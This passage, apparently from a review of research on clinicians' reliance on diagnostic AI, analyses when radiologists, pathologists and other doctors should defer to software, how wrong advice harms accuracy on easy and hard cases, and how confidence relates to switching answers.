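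Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of a finding, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by ten. The radiologist should raise the estimate to 81%. With the estimated weights, they would raise it to only about 46%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people also gave AI advice too little weight, even though the advice was a recommendation in words instead of a probability.

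The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. A faint shadow that worries a radiologist often raises the AI's probability too. If the radiologist then treats that probability as new evidence, they count the shadow twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

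Radiologists who rely little on AI can therefore still be misled by its mistakes. The radiologists in this study gave the AI too little weight overall, yet its predictions still made some of their judgements worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. That conclusion might change if radiologists were better informed, because in the same analysis, many more cases go to a radiologist with AI if the radiologist combines the evidence correctly.

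Radiologists also differ widely in how much they defer to AI in daily practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as they read more than 100,000 scans with software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the software flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Overall, the radiologists rejected 30% at first and 12% by the second year. Whether a particular radiologist was right to reject half depends on how accurate they were compared with the software.

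### When it makes sense to defer

If a question has only two possible answers and the clinician and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. Let *p* be the clinician's unaided accuracy and *q* the AI's, and suppose that they make their errors independently. The chance that the AI is right and the clinician wrong is *q*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the reverse is *p*(1 − *q*). When they disagree, the AI is therefore right with this probability:

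*q*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a trainee 60%. In 100 cases, they will disagree on 44. The AI will be right on 32 of these (73%) and the trainee on 12. A consultant who is right 90% of the time will disagree with the same AI on 26 cases, and the AI will be right on 8 of them (31%). If the trainee and consultant have no other way to tell which answer is right, the trainee should defer to the AI whenever they disagree, while the consultant should always keep their own answer.

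If an experiment counted only harmful switches, the trainee would look gullible. The trainee would give up all 12 correct answers on which the AI was wrong, a harmful-switch rate of 100%, while the consultant's rate would be zero. But deferring to the AI would also correct 32 of the trainee's errors and raise their accuracy from 60% to 80%. The two doctors follow the same sensible rule and differ only in accuracy, yet their harmful-switch rates alone would suggest that experience had made the consultant more sceptical.

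The formula assumes independent errors, which Agarwal and colleagues' results show is unrealistic when doctor and software look at the same image. Shared errors make whichever of the two is more accurate overall even more likely to be right when they disagree. If the trainee and the AI were both wrong on 12 of the 100 cases instead of the 8 expected by chance, they would disagree on only 36, and the AI would be right on 28 of those (78%). For the consultant, four more shared errors would reduce the share of disagreements in which the AI is right from 31% to 22%. The more accurate of the two is also more likely to be right in a disagreement when there are more than two possible diagnoses, although both may then be wrong.

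The rule becomes more complicated when one kind of error is worse than the other. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the radiologists' recommendations for treatment or follow-up that the radiologists typically counted a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who weighs errors this way should act whenever the chance of a finding is above one in three. If half of all patients had the finding, and the doctor and the AI were each as good at spotting it as at excluding it, the 31% chance in the consultant's case would fall just below that threshold. A consultant who was right 88% of the time would face a 35% chance and should order the follow-up, even though the AI would probably be wrong.

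Clinicians also have to estimate the AI's accuracy, and an experiment can mislead them about it. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, so they had reason to overestimate the system's accuracy. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a reasonable response to the accuracy participants have seen.

The formula shows that a higher harmful-switch rate isn't enough to prove bias, but weaker clinicians may still defer for bad reasons. A clinician over-relies on the AI if they defer more than the two accuracies justify, or if they accept a particular suggestion despite having good grounds to reject it.

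### How to separate the two explanations

The best evidence that experience protects readers beyond making them more accurate comes from the Munich aneurysm study. Its three groups of readers judged the harmless spots almost equally well on their own, but the software's false marks swayed the residents far more than the neuroradiologists. Another possible explanation is that the residents had more reason to trust the software, because they found only 69% of the real aneurysms without help. With only three readers in each group, the study can't show which explanation is right.

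A better study would recruit clinicians whose accuracy doesn't match their experience, such as trainees who are unusually good at a task and consultants who rarely perform it. Each would first read one set of cases without advice to measure their accuracy. They would then read a second set twice, once with advice and once without, in random order and several weeks apart. Using separate sets would prevent regression to the mean from creating a false link between accuracy and switching answers. A repeat reading without advice would show how many answers change anyway.

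The researchers would also need to show a random half of the clinicians a correct suggestion for each case and the other half a wrong one, so that wrong advice doesn't fall mainly on the hardest cases. Every clinician should know how often the system is wrong. The researchers could then compare how much each clinician defers with how much they should defer according to the formula.

They would then test whether experience still predicts harmful switches among clinicians with the same unaided accuracy. If accuracy explains why experience seems to protect, a trainee and a consultant who are both right on 75% of cases should give up about the same share of their correct answers. If experience itself protects clinicians, the consultant should give up fewer without rejecting more correct advice.

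This would take more clinicians at each level of experience than most existing experiments had. Suppose each clinician saw 20 cases with wrong advice and would have answered 14 of them correctly without it. Detecting a difference between harmful-switch rates of 50% and 40% would then take about 65 clinicians in each group, if answers from the same person were moderately correlated. With only two cases per clinician, as in the chest X-ray experiment, it would take several times as many.

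The data behind Yu's and Martin's analyses could support a partial version of this test, because 68 of the 227 radiologists read the same X-rays with and without AI. But the predictions came from a real AI, so badly wrong ones were rare and may have occurred mainly on unusual X-rays. Yu and colleagues suggest that future studies use predictions set by the researchers, who could then show the same X-ray with right advice to some radiologists and wrong advice to others.

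## Is wrong advice more harmful on hard cases or easy ones?

A case can be hard for clinicians, for the software or for both. Decision support is most useful when a case is hard only for clinicians. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, five readers looked for strokes on difficult brain scans. They found 74.6% of the strokes without help and 90.6% with software that detected 94.1% on its own. The software also raised false alarms on half of the scans without a stroke, but the readers dismissed most of these, and their specificity fell only from 88.8% to 84.0%.

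Other images are harder for software than for clinicians. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* describes a test on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. At least five radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. A single radiologist would probably do worse than a majority, but anyone who deferred to the software in those instances would usually have given up a correct answer.

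Software can also fail on the same cases as clinicians. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found this in data from a British trial of ImageChecker, a CAD system for mammograms. ImageChecker marked 82% of the 45 cancers that most readers found without help, but only 27% of the 15 that at least half of them missed.

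This overlap removes much of the benefit, because advice can correct an error only if the software is right when the clinician is wrong. The average reader missed about 15 of the 60 cancers without help. ImageChecker marked 41 of the 60 (68%), so it would have marked about ten of the 15 that the average reader missed if its errors had been unrelated to the readers'. A rough calculation from the figures for easier and harder cancers suggests that it marked only about six. (Elsewhere the paper counts 45 marked cancers instead of 41, which would change these numbers slightly.) For the same reason, a new version that marks more cancers will barely help if readers already find the extra ones.

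### Aided and hindered decisions

Povyakalo and colleagues call a decision "aided" if a clinician gets the case wrong alone but right with the software, and "hindered" if the reverse happens. Cases that the clinician gets right both times count equally towards accuracy with and without the software, so they cancel out:

P(right with software) − P(right alone)
= [P(aided) + P(right both times)] − [P(hindered) + P(right both times)]
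= P(aided) − P(hindered)

*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* compared radiologists' accuracy on 500 cases with and without a language model. They were right both times on 362 cases and wrong both times on 10. The model helped in 104 cases (20.8%), where they were right only with it, and hurt in 24 (4.8%), where they were right only without it. Accuracy rose from 77.2% without the model to 93.2% with it.

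An average effect of zero can hide a benefit on one kind of case and harm on another. The table shows what would happen if clinicians switched to the advice half the time when it conflicted with their own answer, whether or not the advice was right. It assumes that each case has two possible answers and that, within each row, the software's errors are unrelated to the clinicians'. All figures are per 100 cases.

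| | Clinician right alone | Software right | Aided | Hindered | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 80 | 90 | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Hard only for clinicians | 40 | 90 | 27 | 2 | +25 |
| Hard only for the software | 80 | 30 | 3 | 28 | −25 |
| Hard for both | 40 | 30 | 9 | 14 | −5 |

The net effect in each row is half the difference between the software's accuracy and the clinician's. Accuracy falls most on cases that are hard only for the software, because clinicians have the most correct answers to lose there. It falls less on cases that are hard for both because of a floor effect: clinicians already get many of these cases wrong without the software.

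But clinicians may not switch equally often on easy and hard cases. If they accepted conflicting advice only 10% of the time on cases they found easy, hindered decisions in the third row would fall from 28 to about 6. So whether wrong advice does more harm on hard cases depends largely on how much more often clinicians accept it on those cases.

### Cancers that the software failed to mark

The trial contained too few cancers that ImageChecker had missed to show how readers respond to such failures. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with CAD. They found so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to read the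 same set without CAD.

| What the software did | Cancers | Found with CAD | Found without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The cancers on mammograms with no marks were the hardest for the readers without CAD. They also showed the largest difference between the groups, with the CAD group finding fewer than half as many. After six experienced readers re-examined the films, the researchers judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers with CAD found 33% of the cancers on unmarked mammograms, and readers without it found 54%.

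The experiment probably overstates the harm, because the two groups contained different people and the researchers could not assign them at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with CAD found fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, where it should have helped them, and recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the nine-point difference on correctly marked cancers and had the same effect on the other cancers, the software's failures account for about 16 points of the 25-point difference on unmarked mammograms and 4 points of the 13-point difference on mammograms where it marked only other areas.

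ImageChecker placed about two marks per case in one evaluation, most of them false, so a mammogram with no marks stood out and may have been especially reassuring. Readers had also learned in the trial that the software was fairly sensitive, and nobody told them that it would do much worse on the new set. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

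Readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less carefully, but there are other explanations. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues suggest that some readers noticed an ambiguous area and then took the missing mark as evidence that it was harmless. Others may have been slower to recall a woman on their first look because they knew they would see the marks before deciding. If either explanation is right, the harm would fall mainly on hard cases, because a reader who is sure they have seen a cancer doesn't need the software to confirm it.

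### The most skilled readers and the hardest cancers

The trial itself allows a fairer comparison because the same people read every case with and without CAD. Taylor and colleagues had 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) read 180 mammograms, including the 60 cancers. The two readings of each mammogram were at least a week apart, in randomised order. CAD had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity, and Taylor and colleagues found no evidence that it affected more and less able readers differently.

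Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the readings of the 60 cancers, using two scores:

- The difficulty of a cancer was the share of readers who missed it without CAD. It averaged 0.24, and 18 of the 60 cancers scored zero because every reader found them.
- A reader's skill was their sensitivity plus their specificity minus 1, both measured without CAD. Someone who recalled 80% of the cancers and cleared 75% of the healthy women would score 0.55. Someone who recalled people at random would score about zero. The readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

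The researchers then fitted two logistic regression models, one for readings without CAD and one for readings with it. Each model used the cancer's difficulty, the reader's skill, their squares and cubes, and products of the two to estimate the log-odds that the reader would recall the cancer. A stepwise procedure kept only the terms that improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Both models kept at least one product term, so the effect of difficulty depended on the reader's skill. Subtracting the first model's estimate from the second's gave the effect of CAD for any combination of reader and cancer.

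The estimates suggested that CAD helped less skilled readers with easier cancers and hindered the most skilled readers with harder ones. The researchers checked this against the raw data by dividing readers at a skill score of 0.65 and cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. Among the 44 less skilled readers, sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six most skilled readers, sensitivity for the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

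Without CAD, those six found 40.4% of the harder cancers, compared with 29.3% for their less skilled colleagues. A fall of 14.5 points would leave them at about 26%, slightly below their colleagues' rate without CAD.

### How much of this finding is real

The evidence for harm to the most skilled readers is weak. Without CAD, these six readers gave 89 usable answers on the harder cancers and got 36 right, so the fall with CAD amounts to about 13 correct answers. The researchers also chose the cut-off for skill after looking at a plot of where CAD seemed to help and hinder. They describe the analysis as exploratory, but the confidence intervals don't account for this choice and are too narrow.

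Regression to the mean could also explain part of the fall, because the researchers chose the six readers by their unaided scores. If these readers' 11-point lead on the harder cancers was entirely luck, losing it at the next reading would account for about three-quarters of the fall. The true share is probably smaller, because the skill score also depended on the 45 easier cancers and the 120 normal mammograms.

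Povyakalo and colleagues reply that readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08), so they don't believe regression to the mean significantly influenced the results. This is a weak defence. With only 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 doesn't show there was no correlation. Sensitivity is also part of the skill score by definition, so a reader who detected more cancers by luck would have both a higher score and a larger expected fall in sensitivity.

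*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), an earlier analysis of the same trial, handles regression to the mean better. It averaged both reader skill and difficulty over the readings with and without CAD, so a reader who got a high average through luck was about as likely to have been lucky with CAD as without it. The most skilled 10–20% of readers still did significantly worse with CAD on abnormalities that about half of the readers missed. This makes it less likely that regression to the mean produced the whole pattern, but the analysis used the same 50 people, so it isn't a replication.

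Wrong advice may not have caused the harm, because this part of the analysis covered only abnormalities that the software had marked correctly. In the 2013 models too, the largest estimated loss for a highly skilled reader was on correctly marked cancers. When the researchers separated correctly marked cancers from the rest in the raw data, neither group showed a significant effect. The best readers may have found the marks distracting, or learned to discount them because so many were false. In either case, using CAD would still have caused harm, but not through over-reliance.

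In the 2008 analysis, when CAD failed to mark a cancerous area correctly, readers were 3.7 percentage points less likely to judge the area suspicious with CAD than without it. When CAD marked the area correctly, they were 2.0 points more likely to do so. The two effects almost cancelled out, which helps explain why the trial found no average effect. The 3.7-point loss is much smaller than the differences in the 2004 experiment, but it is more trustworthy because it compares the same readers.

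Counting recalls, the usual measure, can hide some of the harm. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with less obvious cancers, the reader had picked out the wrong area. These recalls count as correct even though the reader missed the cancer.

### Liver tumours

Pathology provides a clearer comparison of wrong advice on easy and hard cases. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), 11 pathologists classified 80 slides as one of two kinds of liver cancer, once with an AI system and once without. The researchers used tumour grade as a proxy for difficulty. Grade 3 tumours are harder to classify because they have lost most of the features of the tissue they came from.

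| | Grades 1 and 2 (easier) | Grade 3 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 91.7% | 76.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 98.2% | 94.7% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 65.4% | 31.0% |

Wrong advice appears to have lowered the pathologists' accuracy by 26 percentage points on the easier slides and 45 on the harder ones. These were net losses of 29% and 59% of their correct answers. Right advice removed about 78% of their errors at both levels of difficulty. The pathologists therefore seem to have become worse at rejecting wrong advice as the slides got harder, rather than more willing to accept advice in general.

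This comparison is flawed, however, because the unaided figures cover all slides of each grade, including those that the AI classified correctly. If the AI tended to fail on slides that were harder for pathologists, their unaided accuracy on those slides was lower than the table suggests, and wrong advice did less damage. The table could overstate the damage more for hard slides than for easy ones. Kiani and colleagues compared the same slides with and without AI across all grades combined, and found that wrong advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter. Wrong advice was therefore clearly harmful overall, but it is less certain that it was twice as harmful on hard slides.

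The answer also depends on whether harm is measured by the change in odds or by the number of errors. In the table, wrong advice has almost the same effect on the odds of being right, multiplying them by about 0.17 on the easier slides and 0.14 on the harder ones. After a reduction of that size, a pathologist who started with 11-to-1 odds of being right will still usually be right, but one who started at 3 to 1 will usually be wrong. Wrong advice could therefore be equally persuasive on easy and hard slides and still produce more errors on the hard ones.

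### Newer experiments

In a recent simulation, AI seemed to help most on hard cases and do harm on easy ones. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses as they talked. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. With AI, they were 43.9 percentage points more likely to include the right one in the hardest quarter of cases, and 7.7 points less likely in the easiest quarter.

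Regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern, because the researchers used the same unaided consultations, only about three per case, to score difficulty and to measure the effect of AI. If doctors had a 65% chance of getting each case right, with or without AI, all three unaided doctors would be right on about 27% of cases by luck. Those cases would look perfectly easy, and AI would seem to lower accuracy on them from 100% to 65%. Cases that all three got wrong would show a large false benefit. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the result as a hypothesis.

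Their data on wrong suggestions are more useful. When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, 57% of the doctors who saw them put a matching diagnosis first, but so did 40% of the doctors who had not. Much of what looks like over-reliance on hard cases may therefore be doctors and software making the same mistake independently. The remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the researchers did not report it separately for hard and easy cases.

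Advice was also worse on hard cases in an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations for fluids and blood-pressure drugs seemed better than the doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared for patients whose possible treatments varied widely and for those with abnormal results in several organ systems. The advantage did not shrink significantly for the most severely ill, so the sickest patients were not necessarily the hardest for the software.

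The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. Without AI, 47.1% of the physicians' choices were treatments that an expert panel considered optimal. With a single AI recommendation, 56.3% were, although always following the recommendation would have produced only 31.8%. The difference between having the recommendation and having no AI was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but there was no sign that the recommendation made decisions worse.

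This was not because the physicians ignored poor recommendations. Seeing a recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, many others chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these choices were often optimal. Some physicians said the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

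Poor advice on a hard case can therefore mislead some physicians without making the group's decisions worse. This may be less likely when the decision is whether to recall a woman for more tests, because a reader can't partly follow that advice. The format of the advice also mattered. Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid instead of a recommendation. When the list was poor, the share who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, even though some of those treatments were good. The experiment included no easy cases, so it can't show whether physicians handle poor advice better on those.

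### More switching, more harm or both

Clinicians are probably more likely to give up a correct answer after wrong advice when the case is hard. The liver study suggests this, as does the 2004 mammography experiment, in which the largest losses were on the cancers that readers without CAD found hardest. Neither study settles the question, because the software's errors were not spread randomly across easy and hard cases. Lyell and colleagues did control when the software was wrong, but their complex prescribing scenarios were hardly more difficult than their simple ones.

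More switching doesn't always mean more harm. The loss of accuracy is the clinician's unaided accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers they give up, again assuming that wrong advice never corrects an error. At the rates in the liver study, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 26 points on easy slides, where pathologists start at 92%, and by 45 points on hard ones, where they start at 76%. If they started at 40% on still harder slides and gave up 59% of their correct answers, as on the hard slides, they would lose 24 points, slightly less than on the easy slides. Harm is therefore likely to peak on cases of intermediate difficulty, which clinicians often get right but without much certainty. The 2013 mammography models fit this pattern, since the largest estimated loss across all the cancers was at a difficulty of 0.5.

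The total harm also depends on how often the software fails on each kind of case. In the British trial, ImageChecker missed 11 of the harder cancers and eight of the easier ones. An average reader working alone would have found about seven of those eight but only three or four of the 11. If readers gave up correct answers at the rates in the liver study, they would miss about two more cancers in each group.

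## Does a clinician's confidence predict whether they will switch to the advice?

Clinicians who are unsure of their initial answer are more likely to change it after seeing advice. In two studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, less confident clinicians switched more often when the software disagreed with them, and other research supports this. But most of these studies counted every switch, including those that corrected a mistake, so it is less certain whether low confidence also leads to more harmful switches.

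The pattern concerns confidence before the advice, which researchers can't measure in an AI-first reading.

### Who changes their mind

In *Do physicians value decision support?* (Dreiseitl and Binder, 2005), 52 dermatologists rated how malignant 25 skin lesions looked and decided whether to remove each one. They then saw the software's rating and recommendation and could revise their own. When the software's output contradicted their diagnosis, they changed it 24% of the time, and significantly less often if they had been confident. Experienced dermatologists also changed it slightly less often.

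The dermatologists were about as willing to follow advice to leave a lesion alone as advice to remove it. That is a little surprising, since leaving a melanoma in place is a much worse mistake than removing a harmless mole.

Radiology residents were also more likely to change their answers when their initial confidence was low. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents in Romania assessed mammograms of 223 breasts, first alone and then, four weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The second time, they could also see their own first answers. They changed the BI-RADS category in 27.0% of readings where their initial confidence had been 2 out of 5, compared with 3.6% where it had been 5.

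Of the 216 changed categories, 131 moved closer to the category chosen by two expert radiologists and 80 moved further away. Cîrlig and colleagues don't break these down by initial confidence, so the changes residents made when they were unsure may have been corrections, errors or both. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, because people's uncertain answers tend to vary more between readings. The study had no second reading without AI to measure that variation.

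### An experiment with general practitioners

Goddard tested confidence, experience, trust and case difficulty together in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). The experiment was also published as a journal article in 2014. Twenty-six British general practitioners (GPs) each prescribed for 20 written cases, rated their confidence on a six-point scale, saw the software's advice and could then change the prescription. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases, assigned at random in equal proportions to medium and hard cases.

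The GPs changed 117 of their 520 prescriptions. Their confidence had averaged 3.76 in the prescriptions they changed and 4.5 in those they kept. The table shows which other factors were associated with more changes.

| | All changes | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the prescription | More | Not reported |
| Fewer years of clinical experience | More | More, but could be chance |
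| High trust in this particular software | More | More, but could be chance |
| Hard case | More, but could be chance | No clear difference |
| High trust in decision support in general | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Frequent use of decision support | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Only 27 switches were harmful, too few to reveal any but large effects. Another 68 changes corrected an error. If the GPs were initially right on about half of the cases in each group, as they were overall, they gave up roughly 34% of their correct answers after wrong advice and corrected roughly 38% of their errors after right advice. Doubt made them more open to advice, but they were still poor at judging it and seem to have followed good and bad advice about equally readily.

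Confidence better predicted which decisions a GP would change than which GPs would change the most decisions. In Goddard's study, the difference in the number of changes between more and less confident GPs could have been due to chance, but with only 26 GPs, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

The result for trust is hard to interpret because Goddard asked the GPs how much they trusted the software only after they had used it, so some may have reported trusting it because they had followed it. Four GPs called the advice unreliable, but each had still changed two to four prescriptions after seeing it, and two of them had made harmful switches.

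GPs with more years of experience tended to change fewer prescriptions (a correlation of −0.61), but they were not significantly more accurate or more confident before the advice. Accuracy and confidence therefore don't seem to explain the effect of experience. Experienced GPs may have been less willing to change their minds. The correlation between experience and correct prescriptions was 0.23 before the advice and −0.19 after it. Both could be due to chance, but they are consistent with experienced GPs missing some useful corrections.

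The experiment may exaggerate how much GPs rely on advice when unsure. They couldn't reread the case after seeing the advice, so a doubtful GP had to choose between the software and their own memory. The volunteers may also have been atypical, since Goddard's recruitment included emails to about 3,000 people.

### When low confidence is a useful warning

Low confidence helps clinicians decide when to take advice only if they feel less sure about the cases they are likely to get wrong. Suppose two clinicians each judge 100 cases with two possible answers, and each gets 70 right. Both keep their own answer when they feel 90% sure and adopt the software's when they feel 50% sure. The software is right 80% of the time, regardless of how sure the clinician feels.

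| | Calibrated clinician | Overconfident clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Feels 90% sure | Right on 45 of 50 | Right on 65 of 90 |
| Feels 50% sure | Right on 25 of 50 | Right on 5 of 10 |
| Right without advice | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Right with advice | 85 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Harmful switches | 5 | 1 |

The calibrated clinician gains 15 correct answers because they take advice where they need it. The overconfident clinician gains only 3, because 25 of their 30 errors are on cases where they feel sure. The overconfident clinician would still appear safer in a study that counted only harmful switches.

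A clinician's confidence can be well calibrated on average without showing which answers they should doubt. For example, a clinician who felt 70% sure of every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but they would be as sure of their wrong answers as of their correct ones.

In 2005, Friedman and colleagues tested whether doctors know when they are right. According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005), they gave difficult written cases to senior medical students, third-year residents and faculty internists. After each diagnosis, participants rated from 1 to 4 whether they would ask for further help, and the researchers used this rating as a stand-in for confidence. Confidence was "aligned" if the participant was confident and right, or doubtful and wrong.

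Faculty were right on 50% of cases and residents on 44%, but their confidence matched whether they were right about equally often (64% and 63% of cases). Students' confidence matched most often, at 78%, because they knew the cases were too hard for them. If the three groups were the same size, the students were right on only about 26% of cases, so a student who doubted every diagnosis would have had a 74% match.

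By a rough calculation from the published figures, faculty were right about 68% of the time when they felt confident and about 38% when they had doubts. For residents, the figures were 59% and 35%. Confidence therefore helped predict whether a diagnosis was right, perhaps slightly more for faculty, but many of the diagnoses that doctors doubted were right.

In every 100 cases, faculty doubted about 23 of their 50 correct diagnoses. Friedman warned that a doctor who asks for help with a correct diagnosis may abandon it because of the advice. Faculty were also confident about 13 of their 50 wrong diagnoses, and probably wouldn't have asked for help with those. Software that waited for a request would miss these errors, and Friedman concluded that it should sometimes offer advice unasked.

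The study probably overstates how often doctors underrate themselves. A doctor who is 80% sure of a serious diagnosis may sensibly look it up, and the researchers would have counted that as doubt.

Confidence can also be a poor guide to case difficulty. In an experiment without decision support, 118 American general internists each diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. On the harder cases, wrong advice could have overturned few correct diagnoses, so the greater risk would have been that the internists were too confident to accept correct advice.

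### How advice changes confidence

Advice usually makes clinicians more confident. Hedman and colleagues found that doctors' and students' confidence rose modestly but significantly when they saw the AI's suggestions about eardrums. The GPs' average confidence rose from 4.36 to 4.54, although this could be chance (two-sided p ≈ 0.10). Greater confidence is reasonable if advice also makes clinicians more accurate, as it did in both experiments. But the GPs were as confident after a harmful switch as after a correction, so their confidence gave them no reason to reconsider their new errors.

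The clearest evidence that bad advice can inflate confidence comes from *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical placements. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 saw correct AI explanations, a second group of 37 saw plausible but misleading ones, and a third group of 37 saw none. The figures below come from the news report *Study* (Solan, 2026).

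| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of errors that matched the misleading explanation's answer | 25% | 30% | 70% |

In Teng and colleagues' study, misleading explanations raised students' confidence as much as correct ones did, but cut their accuracy by more than half. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but the study found no evidence of this difference among students who saw misleading explanations. Those students could not have used their own doubts to decide which answers to check.

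Low accuracy probably explains part of this result. The misleading group gave only about 83 right answers out of 925, and many of those were probably guesses. Students have no reason to feel surer of a correct guess than of a wrong one.

Correct explanations also helped oddly little. Students in the misleading group chose the answer that the explanation favoured on about 64% of questions, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. If correct explanations had been equally persuasive, they would have raised accuracy far above 23%. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to one answer. The trial shows that false explanations can mislead beginners badly, but it is weaker evidence that wrong advice is inherently more persuasive than right advice.

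The questions were hard for these students and the misleading explanations were entirely wrong by design, so the effect would probably be smaller with ordinary software. But *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also found that students at a similar stage did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence.

Trained clinicians sometimes become less confident when the advice is wrong. *Automation bias in medicine* (2018) analysed 9,000 ECG readings by doctors in advanced training in cardiology and other fields. A third of the ECGs came with no automated diagnosis, a third with a single diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and the rest with several diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues list this study among those in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' confidence in their decisions, although one study in their review found otherwise.

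A likely reason for the difference is that doctors who can read an ECG notice when the printed diagnosis doesn't fit the tracing, and may feel uneasy even if they accept it. Students who can't answer the question have little to compare the explanation with. But explanations don't always damage calibration. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, written explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, though the software was right on most of the images.

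### Feeling surer without changing the answer

Software can also change a clinician's confidence without changing the answer, and researchers who record only answers would miss this. The Romanian residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of the 2,230 readings, about twice as often as they changed the BI-RADS category. In 325 readings, they changed only their confidence. Overall, their confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57.

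The residents changed only their confidence 325 times, and for 271 of these changes (83.4%) they said the reason was that they trusted the AI over their first judgement. They attributed only 18 to the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that changes in confidence alone may reflect passive reassurance.

The residents' form probably inflated the figure for trust. It offered three reasons: the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding, they trusted the AI over their initial judgement, or something else. Residents who felt surer because the AI agreed with them had no specific option for that, and may have chosen trust as the closest.

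In 200 of the 325 readings, the AI marked nothing suspicious. Residents changed only their confidence in 14% of these, compared with 17% of readings in which the AI reported high suspicion, so an unmarked mammogram was not especially reassuring. Reassurance could matter for omission errors because it may make a resident less likely to take a second look or ask a colleague. The AI analysed only the standard two-dimensional images, while the residents also had three-dimensional ones, so the residents sometimes had better evidence.

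Confidence rose much more than agreement with the experts. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 increased from 70.0% to 81.3%, but the share in which the resident chose exactly the experts' category rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Overall agreement on whether a breast needed a biopsy-level category (4 or 5) rose from 90.9% to 92.3%. Seeing the same images again may explain part of the rise in confidence.

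### Whether confidence protects or only tracks accuracy

Confident clinicians may resist wrong advice because they feel sure, or because they are more often right and have better grounds to reject it. The two explanations lead to different predictions about overconfident clinicians. If the resistance comes from feeling sure, they will reject advice as often as equally confident colleagues who are more accurate. If it comes from accuracy, they will switch about as often as other clinicians who are equally accurate.

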